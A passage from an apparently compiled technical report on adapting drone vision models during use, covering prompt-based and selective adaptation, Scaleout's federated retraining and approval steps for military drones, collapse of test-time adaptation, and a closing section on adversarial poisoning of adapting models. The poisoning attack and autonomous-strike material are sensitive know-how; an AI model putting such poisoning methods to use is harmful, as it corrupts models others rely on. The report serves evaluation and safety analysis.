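A drone's earlier flights also affect how quickly it adapts. Remembrall's base model took 260 seconds of a typical video to reach the point where each retraining needed less than five seconds. Starting from a model that had already adapted to a similar place cut this to 190 seconds, but a model carried over from a city to the countryside took 355. Two drones that left the factory with the same approved model can therefore fly over the same field with different weights and adapt at different speeds.

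### How AdaptFly searches for prompts

*AdaptFly* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class such as road, roof or tree. The network is a transformer that cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and updates each token using the others. A prompt is either a set of small colour changes to a few pixels of the image or a few extra tokens placed before the patch tokens.

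A well-equipped drone searches for a pixel prompt whenever the values in the network's early layers differ sharply from their recent average. It first runs the network several times with random parts switched off and marks the 0.1 percent of pixels where the predictions are least certain. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, that is 262 pixels, or 786 colour values to set.

The program then tries out changes to those values. In the version for drone hardware, it draws eight random prompts, runs the network once with each, and keeps the prompts that give the most confident output. It draws the next eight from a distribution centred on these, and continues for five rounds in total. The search takes 40 forward runs and no backward ones, so the drone doesn't need the extra memory that back-propagation uses. Because the search selects prompts by confidence, it can keep one that produces a wrong answer.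 In later frames, the program moves the prompt along with the picture instead of searching again.

Weaker drones skip the search. The well-equipped drone sends its result to a server on a ground vehicle, which converts the pixel changes into a prompt of eight extra tokens, about 6,000 numbers in all. The conversion uses gradients, but only to adjust the tokens. A weaker drone compares its current view with the views stored alongside each prompt and fetches the prompts whose views match best.

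Chen and colleagues count the Jetson Nano among the computers too weak for gradient-based adaptation in real time. Remembrall trains on a Jetson Nano, but doing so leaves the drone without vision for a few seconds out of every thirty seconds.

### Segmentation results and a flight in the rain

The usual score for segmentation is the area where the prediction and the truth agree on a class, divided by the total area labeled as that class in either one, averaged over the classes. Chen and colleagues started with a network trained on street-level city photographs and tested it on two sets of drone images.

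| Version | Score on VDD (%) | Score on UAVid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.3 | 66.2 |
| Weaker drone, fetched prompts | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| Well-equipped drone, own search | 67.5 | 73.0 |

On UAVid, the average score rose for every class. The score for people improved from 29.0 to 36.2 and remained by far the lowest.

These scores come from a desktop graphics card. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a drone-sized computer, the search took 1.1 seconds per image at 15 watts and raised the score by 3.8 points, compared with 0.15 seconds and 4.5 points on the desktop card. A drone could therefore run the search occasionally, but not on every frame.

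The researchers also flew one well-equipped drone and two weaker ones over a campus, under cloud and in heavy rain. They judged the results by looking at example images, in which AdaptFly kept the outlines of roads and vegetation better than a rival method. They report no accuracy figures from the flights, and nothing suggests the segmentation steered the aircraft.

### Do fixed weights make approval easier?

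AdaptFly never changes the network's weights, but its prompts can still invalidate the network's approval, because an approval test measures outputs, which depend on both the weights and the prompt. Suppose the toy detector from the first section keeps its weights of 0.5 and 0.4, but a prompt lowers every brightness reading by 0.8. The water tank's score falls from 0.9 to 0.58, just below the threshold of 0.6, so the false alarm disappears. But the desert truck's score also falls, from 0.7 to 0.38, so the detector misses it, as it did after retraining.

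Fixed weights have practical advantages. Removing the prompt restores the approved model at once, and a prompt of 6,000 numbers is small enough to log every time it changes. An authority could also test each prompt in a closed library with the approved weights in advance, and allow the drone to choose only from that library.

In AdaptFly as published, the well-equipped drone creates a new prompt for each new setting. The server merges similar prompts into untested averages, and a weaker drone may join several prompts in sequence. If it can pick any three from a library of 100, there are 161,700 combinations before counting different orders. Because the drones share prompts, one bad prompt can reach the whole fleet, whereas a bad Remembrall update stays on one drone.

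A similar gap appears in *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), which presents a method for tracking another drone by camera. The method freezes every learned parameter but recalculates the stored averages in some normalisation layers as the video comes in. A rule that banned only changes to learned weights would allow both methods, although both change what the model reports.

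### Choosing when to adapt

Most work on adapting a model from unlabelled data during use concerns image classification. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls the approach barely explored for object detectors, where both the boxes and the class scores may need to change. Some work covers tracking, in which a model follows one object from frame to frame, and it suggests that models should not adapt all the time.

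In *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied drone footage that switches between an ordinary and a thermal camera. They applied 13 existing adaptation methods to a tracker called SARLA. Without adaptation, the tracker placed the target's centre within 20 pixels of its true position in 50.6 percent of frames. Nine of the 13 methods lowered that figure.

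Their own method restricts when the tracker learns and what it may change. The program checks whether to update the tracker every tenth frame. The tracker produces a map of scores for where the target might be, and the program skips the update if the scores are too spread out. It also discards any training signal whose loss is far above its recent average. An update changes only the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers.

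The two training signals need no labels. In the first, the program shifts the network's internal picture of the scene by a known distance, and the estimated position of the target should move by the same distance. In the second, the tracker uses the current frame to find the target again in the previous frame.

The overall share of accurate frames rose to 53.19 percent. Almost all the gain came after the camera switched, when the share rose from 43.3 to 46.31 percent. Without the rules for skipping updates and signals, the overall share was 52.1 percent. The researchers appear to have chosen their settings using the same footage they tested on, so the gain may be smaller on other footage. On a second set of videos, the gain was 0.79 points after they had adjusted two settings.

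Xiao and colleagues also repeated the whole test with four seeds. The results ranged from 52.54 to 53.19 percent, so the published figure is the best of the four. This spread is far smaller than Remembrall's 38 percent, perhaps because the seed affects less of the process here and the updates change few parameters. But each result is an average over 216 videos, which could hide large differences between seeds on single videos.

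The researchers acknowledge that the skipping rule can fail. If the tracker has locked on to a similar object nearby, its score map can be sharply concentrated, and the update goes ahead on the wrong target. They have tested the method only on a desktop graphics card, not on a drone's computer, and adaptation cut the speed there from 106 frames a second to 73.

### Average accuracy and the worst update

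All these systems aim to improve average accuracy. *ECCO* (2025), a later system for groups of cameras, describes the goal of work such as Ekya and RECL as accuracy per unit of GPU. That goal suits a traffic camera better than a drone that uses its model to steer.

A median can hide rare but severe failures. If 95 of 100 updates raise a model's accuracy from 60 to 75 percent and the other five cut it to 10, the median accuracy after an update is 75 percent and the mean is nearly 72, so the updates look clearly successful by either measure. Ramanujam and colleagues report the median video and the range of the middle half, which leaves out the worst quarter of videos.

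Khani and colleagues did measure worst-case accuracy. When eight cameras shared a server, continuous retraining scored 7 percent or less on a standard measure of detection accuracy in the worst hundredth of video segments. Always choosing the best stored model would have scored 24 percent. Delay was part of the problem. After one car entered a tunnel, retraining took about 80 seconds to restore accuracy. A drone flying at 15 metres a second would cover 1.2 kilometres in that time.

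Those figures describe stretches of video, though, not individual updates. None of the studies reports how often an update makes a model worse than the one it replaces, or how many negative flips it causes. In Remembrall, a bad specialised model would process about 400 frames before the next one took over. By then, interpolation would already have mixed 5 or 30 percent of the bad model's weights into the base model that the next one starts from.

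## Retraining on the ground between flights: Scaleout's military system

A computer on the ground can test a retrained model while the drone keeps flying with the old one. Remembrall cannot do this because its small processor stops detecting objects while it trains. Scaleout, Andreas Hellander's company, sells software for retraining on the ground, and its system is the best-documented recent military example. Most of the documentation comes from Scaleout and its suppliers, who explain the procedure in some detail but say little about how well the retrained detectors work.

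Researchers from Uppsala University founded Scaleout in 2018 to train models on computers already installed in trucks and other vehicles. They turned to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*.

### From drone footage to a new model

The drone runs YOLOv8 nano, a small detector in a file of about 10.7 MB. Training takes place on a ground node, which can be a rugged server, a laptop or a small Jetson computer. Ultralytics (2026), the company behind YOLOv8, published an account of the process as a customer story. Hellander added the testing steps in his interview with TechRadar. Together they give this sequence:

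1. The drone films the area while its current model runs, and the footage goes to the ground node.
2. Software on the node picks out the frames most likely to improve the model, such as those with uncertain detections, unfamiliar objects or changed conditions. Engineers call this active learning.
3. An operator labels the objects in those frames.
4. The node fine-tunes the model with a few passes through the labelled frames. The result is a candidate, which no drone uses yet.
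5. The node tests the candidate against a benchmark, a set of images with known answers.
6. The candidate may also run in shadow mode. It processes the same video as the current model, but nothing acts on its output.
7. An operator approves the candidate, and the software sends it to the drones.

Active learning saves the operator from watching hours of video, but a detector can be wrong without being uncertain. If it misses a zebra-striped truck completely, it produces no uncertain detection to flag. The search for unfamiliar objects might still find the truck, depending on how the software defines "unfamiliar", which neither account explains.

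The small file makes the system practical over a poor radio link. At one megabit per second, sending 10.7 MB takes about a minute and a half, while 100 GB of footage would take more than nine days. Ultralytics reports that a new model now takes hours instead of weeks, but gives no timings from a particular exercise.

Only Hellander mentions the benchmark, shadow mode and approval. Ultralytics' account goes straight from training to deployment. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout's engineers, says the software can push updated models to whole swarms "without manual intervention" but does not mention approval. That would fit Hellander's description if an operator approves the model first and only the delivery is automatic.

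### Merging models from several sites

Federated learning lets several sites improve one model without sharing their footage. A server sends every site the same model, each site trains it on its own images, and only the changes to the weights go back. The server then merges them. A code example on Scaleout's product page uses the standard method, federated averaging, which gives more influence to sites with more images:

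merged weights = sum over all sites of (site's share of the images × site's weights)

The server sends out the merged model, and the next round begins. If one battalion encounters a new camouflage pattern, the other battalions' detectors can learn to recognize it without receiving any images of it. Experiments on drone images suggest that a merged detector usually performs better than one trained at a single site.

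However, the merged model is new, and it may fail tests that the individual sites' models passed. The toy detector from the first section shows how. Suppose two sites have equal numbers of images. The city site returns the weights it got from the water tank correction, 0.32 and 0.22. The desert site returns the original weights, 0.5 and 0.4, because its detector already finds the truck. Each model passes its own site's test.

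The averaged weights are 0.41 and 0.31. With them, the tank scores 0.72, so the false alarm returns. The truck scores 0.565, just under the threshold of 0.6, so the detector misses it. The merged model gets both objects wrong, although the model that both sites started from got the truck right. Weights of 0.8 and −0.3 would handle both objects, and further rounds of training might reach similar weights, but a unit that installed the model after the first round would be worse off than before.

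A real network has millions of weights and far more ways to work at both sites, so such a complete failure is less likely. The merged model still needs a test against every site's benchmark. If the images have to stay at the sites, the server can't run those tests, so each site would have to download the merged model, test it and report back before release. Scaleout's product page describes the cycle as packaging the code, training locally, merging and sending out the result, with no test between the last two steps, though Hellander told TechRadar that the shared updates need validation and auditing.

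Sites can also fine-tune the merged model for their own use. If ten sites do so, there are eleven models to check after each round, including the merged one. Merging can also spread a mistake from one site to all the others, whether it comes from a careless label or from an enemy. Scaleout appears to be aware of this danger, since it offers a toolkit that simulates poisoned data and similar attacks.

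### The NATO project

Scaleout developed the system partly through the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), a NATO body that supports companies whose products have both civilian and military uses. DIANA selected Scaleout for its 2025 programme, with a project called Federated Aerial Intelligence for Recon (FEDAIR). The support included 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

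When it announced the project, Scaleout (2024) wrote that models would update on drones, operators' tablets or field command posts. Accounts of the trial focus more on work done on the ground. Oracle reports that the rugged portable computers it supplied served as local command centres and merged updates while cut off from central command. Ultralytics describes operators fine-tuning YOLOv8 on field data that they could not move.

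Oracle sells the computers and Ultralytics licenses the detector, so both have an interest in the trial's success. Uppsala University, where Hellander does his research, published a third account, *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025), which describes Scaleout's selection for the programme but not the trial. Only the two business partners, then, provide evidence that the trial took place and that the software ran on field hardware. Neither reports how many images the operators labelled, how accurate the detector was before and after retraining, or whether anyone rejected a candidate.

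### A strike with fixed weights

The best-known demonstration took place in January 2026 at Karlskoga, Sweden, where BAE Systems Bofors was showing ALMA, its Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition. A loitering munition is an aircraft that searches an area before it attacks. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits, and one of them pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. Tom's Hardware reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

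Scaleout's engineers describe a flight at Karlskoga at −18°C in which YOLOv8 nano ran on a Jetson Orin Nano at 30 frames a second. Other software aboard estimated where each object was, ranked the targets and steered the drone. All of this is inference, and the engineers discuss retraining separately, as something ground stations do with data from their own units.

This flight was probably part of the same event as the public demonstration with BAE, although Tom's Hardware treats it as a separate demonstration. Hellander gives the same temperature, −18°C, for the public demonstration, but the engineers list different target vehicles. The engineers call the conditions "arctic", but Karlskoga lies about 800 kilometres south of the Arctic Circle.

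The accounts also differ about the radio link. Scaleout's engineers write that the drone had no network connection, while TechRadar reports a continuous one. Both can be true if the link was there for the standby pilot and the drone's software did not use it. TechRadar points out that BAE's release about the event does not mention the strike, so the public details come mainly from Scaleout's video and posts. Because the demonstration used a fixed model, it is evidence about autonomous targeting but not about whether retraining works.

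### The node that lost its connection

In June 2026, Scaleout described a test with the Swedish Air Force that is more relevant to retraining. Tom's Hardware summarises the company's post. One ground node, ALPHA, was at an air base and had a stable connection. The other, BRAVO, was in a laboratory in Uppsala. The testers first degraded BRAVO's connection and then cut it.

BRAVO kept detecting objects and selecting frames at full speed, and stored its results. When the connection returned, it sent them in a fixed order: a signal that it was working, urgent alerts, signs that the data had changed, model updates, and finally routine measurements.

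Some news reports made the test sound more demanding. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрони НАТО обійдуть РЕБ*, a Ukrainian summary, said that field nodes lost contact and kept training. According to the fuller account, the laboratory node lost contact, and the work that continued was active learning, which in Hellander's usage means choosing frames for a person to label and leaves the weights unchanged. BRAVO may also have done some training, since model updates were on its list, but Tom's Hardware mentions no retrained detector or change in accuracy.

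The test therefore supports only the narrower claim that a node can survive a lost connection and catch up later. That ability is useful for field retraining. The Air Force already holds a licence for the software, but Tom's Hardware notes that there is no NATO procurement order and that nobody has used the system in combat.

### Do the models learn during a mission?

In September 2026, other outlets summarised an Ars Technica article about Scaleout, but they disagree on where the learning happens. 24 Kanal reported in *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* that the algorithms can train further during the combat mission itself. TecnoAndroid's more detailed summary places the retraining on computers at platoon or company command posts, with new versions going back to the front-line devices when there is an opportunity.

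Hellander's remark, as TecnoAndroid translates it, about releasing several new versions within a single day or operation may have led to the misunderstanding. An operation can include many flights, so a model can change several times during an operation without changing in the air.

Scaleout's marketing adds to the confusion. In its brochure, *Sovereign Edge AI Software*, the company writes that a drone "that loses signal mid-mission continues learning". On its home page, *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, it claims to have enabled drones to "learn and operate" at the January event. But according to the company's entry with the Swedish defence industry association, SOFF's *Scaleout Systems AB*, inference continues when the connection fails. Hellander likewise told TechRadar that a disconnected node carries on with its last approved model.

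In the system that Hellander and Ultralytics describe, a person labels the frames before training starts. A drone that has lost contact has nobody to label its frames, so it could learn only from a self-supervised loss or from a larger model's labels, as in the experiments described earlier. Scaleout mentions neither method for its military detector.

The brochure's claim may still be true of the software in general. Scaleout's programming kit supports training on Jetson computers, and Remembrall shows that even an old Jetson can retrain a detector. A customer could therefore use Scaleout's tools to build a drone that learns in flight. None of the demonstrations shows that anyone has done so, and Hellander's objection to uncontrolled retraining mid-mission suggests he would advise against it.

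Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* is about a partnership between Scaleout and AI Verse, a French company that generates artificial training images. These images come with labels, which could reduce the work for operators. The article relies on a company statement and, despite its headline, describes no model that learned by itself in combat.

### What a benchmark can catch in a day

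Several releases a day leave little time to check each one, but the benchmark itself runs quickly. At 30 images a second, a Jetson Orin Nano could process 10,000 test images in under six minutes. It is much harder to get labelled images of whatever has just changed.

Suppose a unit meets a new type of radar vehicle in the morning and has ten pictures of it available for testing. A candidate detector finds the vehicle in all ten. If the pictures are independent, the unit can be 95 percent confident only that the detector misses fewer than about 26 percent of such vehicles. To get that figure below 5 percent, the unit would need about 60 pictures without a miss. Ten neighbouring frames from one video provide much less evidence than ten independent pictures, because they show nearly the same view.

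It also matters who assembles the benchmark, which the public accounts do not explain. If the same operator labels both the training and test frames, the same mistake can enter both. An operator who mistakes a decoy for a tank will train the detector to report decoys as tanks, and the benchmark will count those reports as correct. A purely local benchmark also cannot reveal that the detector has got worse elsewhere, as the toy detector did when it stopped detecting the desert truck.

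The authority that approved the original model could reduce both problems by supplying a fixed set of images that operators cannot edit. Unlike a nano-drone, a ground node has enough storage for these images. The node could then list the candidate's negative flips. Someone else would still have to label local images for conditions the fixed set does not cover.

Even a well-made detection benchmark can miss errors that matter to the rest of the drone's software. Scaleout's software works out how far away a target is from its apparent size, using the known size of that type of vehicle:

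distance = focal length in pixels × true height ÷ height of the box in pixels

If a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle three metres high in a box 30 pixels high is 100 metres away. If a retrained detector draws its boxes 10 percent smaller in height and width, the box is 27 pixels high and the estimated distance becomes 111 metres. A common detection test accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Here the overlap is 81 percent of that area, so the new detector passes.

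Scaleout's engineers average the estimated position over many frames, and report that the result was within one or two metres of the true position. Averaging removes errors that vary from frame to frame, but not a constant error like this one. The error shrinks as the drone gets closer, but a reconnaissance drone that reports the position from a distance would pass on most of it. A test of a new detector should therefore check the estimated positions as well as the boxes.

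### What shadow mode adds

Shadow mode can expose problems that a fixed set of images doesn't, because the candidate model runs on video from the current camera in current weather. No one has to label the video first. If the candidate reports fifty vehicles where the current model reports three, an operator will notice before any drone relies on it.

However, the comparison shows only where the two models disagree, so it doesn't reveal a vehicle that both miss. The operator has to look at the disputed frames to decide which model is right. A short flight may also contain no example of the target that matters.

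Shadow mode also can't show how the drone would fly with the candidate in control. Scaleout's drone steers towards its chosen target, so the current model's detections affect where the camera points next. A candidate with slightly unsteady bounding boxes might look acceptable on video from that flight and still make the aircraft swerve when it's in control. To find out, someone would have to fly the candidate with a safety pilot or test it in a simulator that responds to its commands.

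### Is the operator equipped to judge?

Ultralytics writes that the people who collect data in the field are rarely machine-learning engineers, and that the software guides non-specialists through reviewing and labelling frames. Having non-specialists label the frames may be an advantage, since a soldier who knows the local vehicles can probably tell a radar truck from a supply truck better than an engineer in Uppsala.

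Approving a model takes different knowledge. The operator has to judge whether the benchmark has enough examples, whether it covers the next mission, and whether the average rose while results for one kind of target got worse. Hellander does not explain what the approval screen shows, whether there is a minimum score, or whether the person who labelled the images may also approve the result. A unit that needs the new model for its next flight is under pressure to accept it.

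Frequent releases make a weak test riskier. If each bad candidate has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the benchmark, and a node produces twenty bad candidates over several weeks, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reusing the same images raises the risk further if engineers adjust the training to do well on them. A second reviewer could help, but only if that person has different test images or knows something that the operator does not.

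### Which version flew?

If a bad model does get through, the unit needs to find every drone that carries it. According to the brochure, Scaleout's control software records each model version, the training session it came from and a hash of the training code package. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if the file changes. The company can also cryptographically sign models for enterprise-tier customers so that a drone can refuse a file from an unknown source, but a bad model can still have a valid signature.

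An investigator could use this record to answer two of Hellander's four questions: which model ran on each platform and what produced it. The brochure also lists training metrics and the condition of each node. Answering the other two questions would require benchmark results and the name of the person who approved the model, which the brochure does not list. To replay an update, an investigator would need data from every site that contributed to it, because the footage stays at the site where the drone filmed it.

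Scaleout's system is designed to keep working when connections are lost, but the central record is then incomplete. Oracle reports that a single portable computer can run all of Scaleout's software without outside contact, so a site could train and release a model before headquarters knows about it. In the Air Force test, model updates came fourth in the order of transmission. Drones that are out of contact also miss releases and keep flying with an older version. Scaleout's software pools detections from different drones in a shared database, but a confidence of 0.7 from yesterday's model may not mean the same as 0.7 from today's. Anyone using the database therefore needs to know which version produced each detection.

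## When adaptation goes wrong: drift, collapse and poisoned data

In Scaleout's procedure, people label the new frames and test the candidate model before any drone uses it. Test-time adaptation omits both steps. The model adjusts to unlabelled data during use, and the adjusted version makes the next prediction. Researchers have mostly studied this on photographs rather than drone video. The correct labels for those photographs are known, though, so an experimenter can run an adapting model beside a frozen copy and see when the adapting model starts to do worse.

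### Training on confidence

Much of the later work builds on a method called Tent. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, needed a training signal that requires no labels, and they chose the entropy of the model's own predictions:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the probabilities the model assigns to the possible classes. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability over many classes and zero when it assigns all of it to one. On degraded photographs, low-entropy predictions were more often correct, so lowering entropy looked like a reasonable substitute for lowering error.

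Tent changes only the normalisation layers. For each batch of incoming images, the program discards the stored means and standard deviations and calculates new ones from the batch. It then takes a gradient step to lower entropy, adjusting only the learned scales and offsets, which make up less than 1 percent of the model's parameters. This step comes after the prediction, so it doesn't affect predictions until the next batch.

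Suppose a model gives an object a probability of 0.6 of being a truck and 0.4 of being a bus. The entropy of this prediction is 0.67 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If an update moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.33, whichever the object really is. The usual supervised loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It falls from 0.51 to 0.11 if the object is a truck, but rises from 0.92 to 2.30 if it is a bus. Entropy training has no right answer to use, so it rewards a wrong prediction as much as an equally confident correct one.

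Wang and colleagues knew that training on one image has a trivial solution, giving all the probability to the most likely class. They therefore average over a batch of images that share the same scales and offsets. This makes the trivial solution harder to reach but does not rule it out, because a model that answers "truck" with complete certainty for all 64 images in a batch also has zero entropy. The nano-drone's model, which returned one pose for every image, had collapsed in a similar way with a different loss.

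Tent worked well in short tests. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other damage, the frozen network misclassified 40.8 percent of images at the highest severity. Recalculating the normalisation statistics cut this to 17.3 percent, and the entropy steps cut it to 14.3 percent. Most of the gain came from recalculating the statistics, which requires no gradient.

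In one test in the same paper, Tent made a network less accurate. The network had been trained on handwritten digits and misread 71.3 percent of digits in photographs of house numbers, which rose to 79.8 percent with Tent. When a network was trained on house numbers and tested on handwriting, Tent cut the error from 18.2 percent to 10.0. A likely reason is that entropy training strengthens whatever the model already predicts. This helps when most predictions are right and harms when most are wrong, but a drone can't measure its accuracy without labels.

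### How a missed truck becomes background

*Continual Adaptation* (2025) reports that most methods for adapting detectors instead use two copies of the detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher processes each new image, and the student trains on the teacher's confident detections, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. The program then moves the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, using the same interpolation that Remembrall applies to its base model.

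The program needs a confidence threshold for keeping detections. In *FogTTA*, Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapt a recent detector to fog this way and keep detections with a confidence of at least 0.3. A higher threshold leaves more real objects without a label, and a lower one lets in more false objects. They compared accuracy at several thresholds, which requires labelled images. A drone in a new place has none, so it would have to use a threshold that somebody chose elsewhere.

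A missing pseudo-label does more harm in detection than in classification. A classifier can skip a low-confidence image, but a detector trains on the whole frame and treats any unlabelled part as background. Suppose fog lowers the score of a real truck to 0.25. The truck gets no pseudo-label, so in the loss that Abedi and colleagues use, the target score for its box is zero. The gradient step lowers the score, so the truck is further below the threshold in the next frame. Training on clearer trucks in the same frame may pull the score back up, because the same weights score both, but a vehicle of an unfamiliar type would benefit less.

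*Generalization Under Scrutiny* describes the same loop in general terms. Noisy pseudo-labels distort the network's features, which then produce noisier pseudo-labels. The survey adds that retraining only a detector's final stage cannot recover an object if the early stages propose no candidate box for it. On a small drone, that final stage takes the least compute to retrain.

Adaptation is more likely to go wrong when many scenes are empty. In *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study cameras that look for damage on engine blades, where the average image contains less than one defect. An image with no detection gives a pseudo-label method almost nothing to learn from, so a single false box can be all it learns from in many frames. They tested earlier adaptation methods on four conditions, one of which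 matched the training images. Six of these methods averaged between 73.9 and 79.4 percent on a standard accuracy score, while a detector of the same family that did not adapt averaged 80.5. Five of the six beat the unadapted detector under changed lighting, where it was weakest, but all six did worse than it on images that matched the training set. The unadapted detector may have used a different feature extractor, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

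Their own method also aligns the mean and spread of the network's features with values stored from the training images, and this alignment works even on frames that show no defect. The method raised accuracy by 13.7 percent under changed lighting and by 2.6 percent against a new background. A reconnaissance drone may film empty fields for most of a flight, so this signal looks more suitable for it than pseudo-labels alone.

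### What recent detectors gain in bad weather

Abedi and colleagues took a detector trained on clear street photographs and had it adapt to similar scenes with artificial fog, seeing each image once. They measured its accuracy on separate foggy images.

| Detector | Accuracy score in fog (%) |
|---|---|
| Best earlier test-time method in the comparison | 33.7 |
| Recent detector, frozen | 56.1 |
| The same detector, adapted without the two safeguards | 56.3 |
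| The same detector, adapted with both safeguards | 57.6 |
| The same detector, trained on labelled fog | 60.8 |

The safeguards are the confidence threshold and a loss that gives less weight to doubtful boxes. Adaptation gained almost nothing without them, but closed about a third of the gap to a detector trained on labelled fog when they were in place. The frozen detector also beat the older adaptive ones by more than 20 points, so replacing an old detector would have helped far more than letting it adapt. The test was one short pass and gives no evidence about longer use.

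In other studies of detectors, the gains from adaptation depend on the conditions. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) shows examples of adaptation removing false detections and recovering objects the original model had missed in low light. *CD-Buffer* (2026) compared several earlier methods in rain and fog of different strengths. One of them, ActMAD, held up under severe conditions but did much worse in moderate rain and light fog, while two others did well in moderate rain and badly in thick fog. A drone that flies from light mist into a fog bank might therefore need to switch methods mid-flight, and none of these detectors has a reliable way to choose one.

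### Seven and a half million images

A short test can miss a slow decline, so Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a long one in *RDumb*. The damage to the images changes gradually, as when fog turns to rain, but the overall difficulty stays constant. Each run has 7.5 million images, equivalent to about 69 hours of video at 30 frames a second. The images come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the test has three levels of difficulty.

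| Method | Accuracy, easy (%) | Accuracy, medium (%) | Accuracy, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics for each batch, no training | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA: Tent's loss, skipping uncertain and repetitive images | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA: ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
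| RDumb: ETA with regular resets | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent ended far below the frozen model at every difficulty level. ETA looked stable on the standard test, where it scored 43.8 percent against the frozen model's 18.0. On the longer test, which is ten times as long, it fell to 1.1 percent at medium difficulty. Recalculating the statistics never scored below the frozen model, probably because each batch starts afresh, so errors don't build up.

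Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed once it is less accurate than the frozen model, whether or not its answers have become nearly constant. All but one of the earlier methods collapsed by that measure with this network. The exception, EATA, collapsed with another type of network, with 38.5 percent accuracy compared with 42.0 percent for the frozen version. A safeguard that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

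RDumb restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates and does nothing else to prevent decline. It works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. Accuracy peaked after about 200 updates, so a reset loses little. On a separate set of damaged images, resetting every 1,000 updates gave 46.7 percent accuracy, and resetting every 125 gave 42.1. An approving authority might accept that loss to limit how far the weights could move. With one network on the hardest images, however, RDumb scored 8.0 percent, below the frozen model's 9.3.

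### Do newer methods hold up?

The teacher-student arrangement was supposed to prevent this decline, because the teacher changes slowly and averages out the student's mistakes. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested four such methods on five long sequences of images, with batch sizes of 10 and 64. In 21 of the 40 cases, the adapted model ended at least one point below the frozen model.

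Their explanation starts with the averaging. At each update, the teacher keeps a share β of its old weights, usually 0.999, and takes the rest from the student. The original weights' direct share of the teacher therefore shrinks by a factor of β at every update. It is 37 percent after 1,000 updates and less than 1 percent after 5,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, including their mistakes, and it produces the pseudo-labels for the next one. Averaging slows this feedback loop but does not stop it.

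Sójka and colleagues broke the feedback loop by setting β to 1, which fixes the teacher at its original weights. The student still adapts and makes the final predictions. With this change, only three of the 40 cases ended at least a point below the frozen model, all with the small batches. The rate of negative flips stayed level, while in most experiments with a moving teacher it rose over time.

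A fixed teacher also holds back useful learning. In one long test, the CoTTA method reached 52.8 percent accuracy with its moving teacher and 35.4 percent with a fixed one, compared with 18.0 percent for the frozen model. However, negative flips with the moving teacher were still rising when the test ended. In another CoTTA run, an even slower-moving teacher gave better accuracy than a fixed teacher after 20 passes through the images, but far worse accuracy after 100. The choice therefore depends on how long the model will run before someone restores it.

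In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) confirm that the problem persists in newer methods. PALM, published in 2025, scored 1.6 percent on the easy version of the long ImageNet test, compared with 33.9 percent for the frozen model. Other methods did well on the easy and medium versions but fell below the frozen model on the hard one.

Their remedy is to reset layers only when the model's predictions are unusually concentrated on a few classes compared with a running average. The program starts with the layers nearest the output and resets more of them when the concentration is further above the average. Adding this to a method called ROID raised accuracy on the hard images from 12.5 to 22.2 percent, while resets at a fixed interval reached 15.4 percent. In a variant where each kind of damage lasted for an unpredictable time, fixed-interval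 resets reached 16.0 percent, slightly below the 16.5 percent ROID reached with no resets.

Concentrated predictions can also be correct. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that, without labels, a program cannot distinguish a collapsed model from a camera that really is pointed at one kind of object. In their test, unnecessary resets did little harm and even improved accuracy, because a run of images of mostly one kind skews the training. Any statistical alarm that monitors a drone's predictions will have the same problem when the drone flies along a column of trucks.

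### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Poisoning exploits the model's ability to learn from new inputs. A deceptive image can make a frozen model wrong only about that image, but it can also make an adapting model wrong about other images that nobody has tampered with. The severity depends on what the adversary knows and how many of the inputs they control.

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, studied an adversary who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch, as an insider might. The adversary controlled 2.5 to 20 percent of each batch of 200 images. With 5 percent, the adversary made the model give a chosen wrong answer about a chosen, unaltered ImageNet photograph in at least 92.8 percent of trials, for all six adaptation methods tested. With 10 percent, the adversary could also raise the general error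 rate on unaltered photographs from 43–48 percent to 70–79 percent.

Most of this damage did not require any change to the learned weights. All six methods recalculate the normalisation statistics from the current batch, so each image affects how the network processes the others. The simplest method does only this, and it was the most vulnerable. Banning only changes to the learned weights would therefore not remove this weakness.

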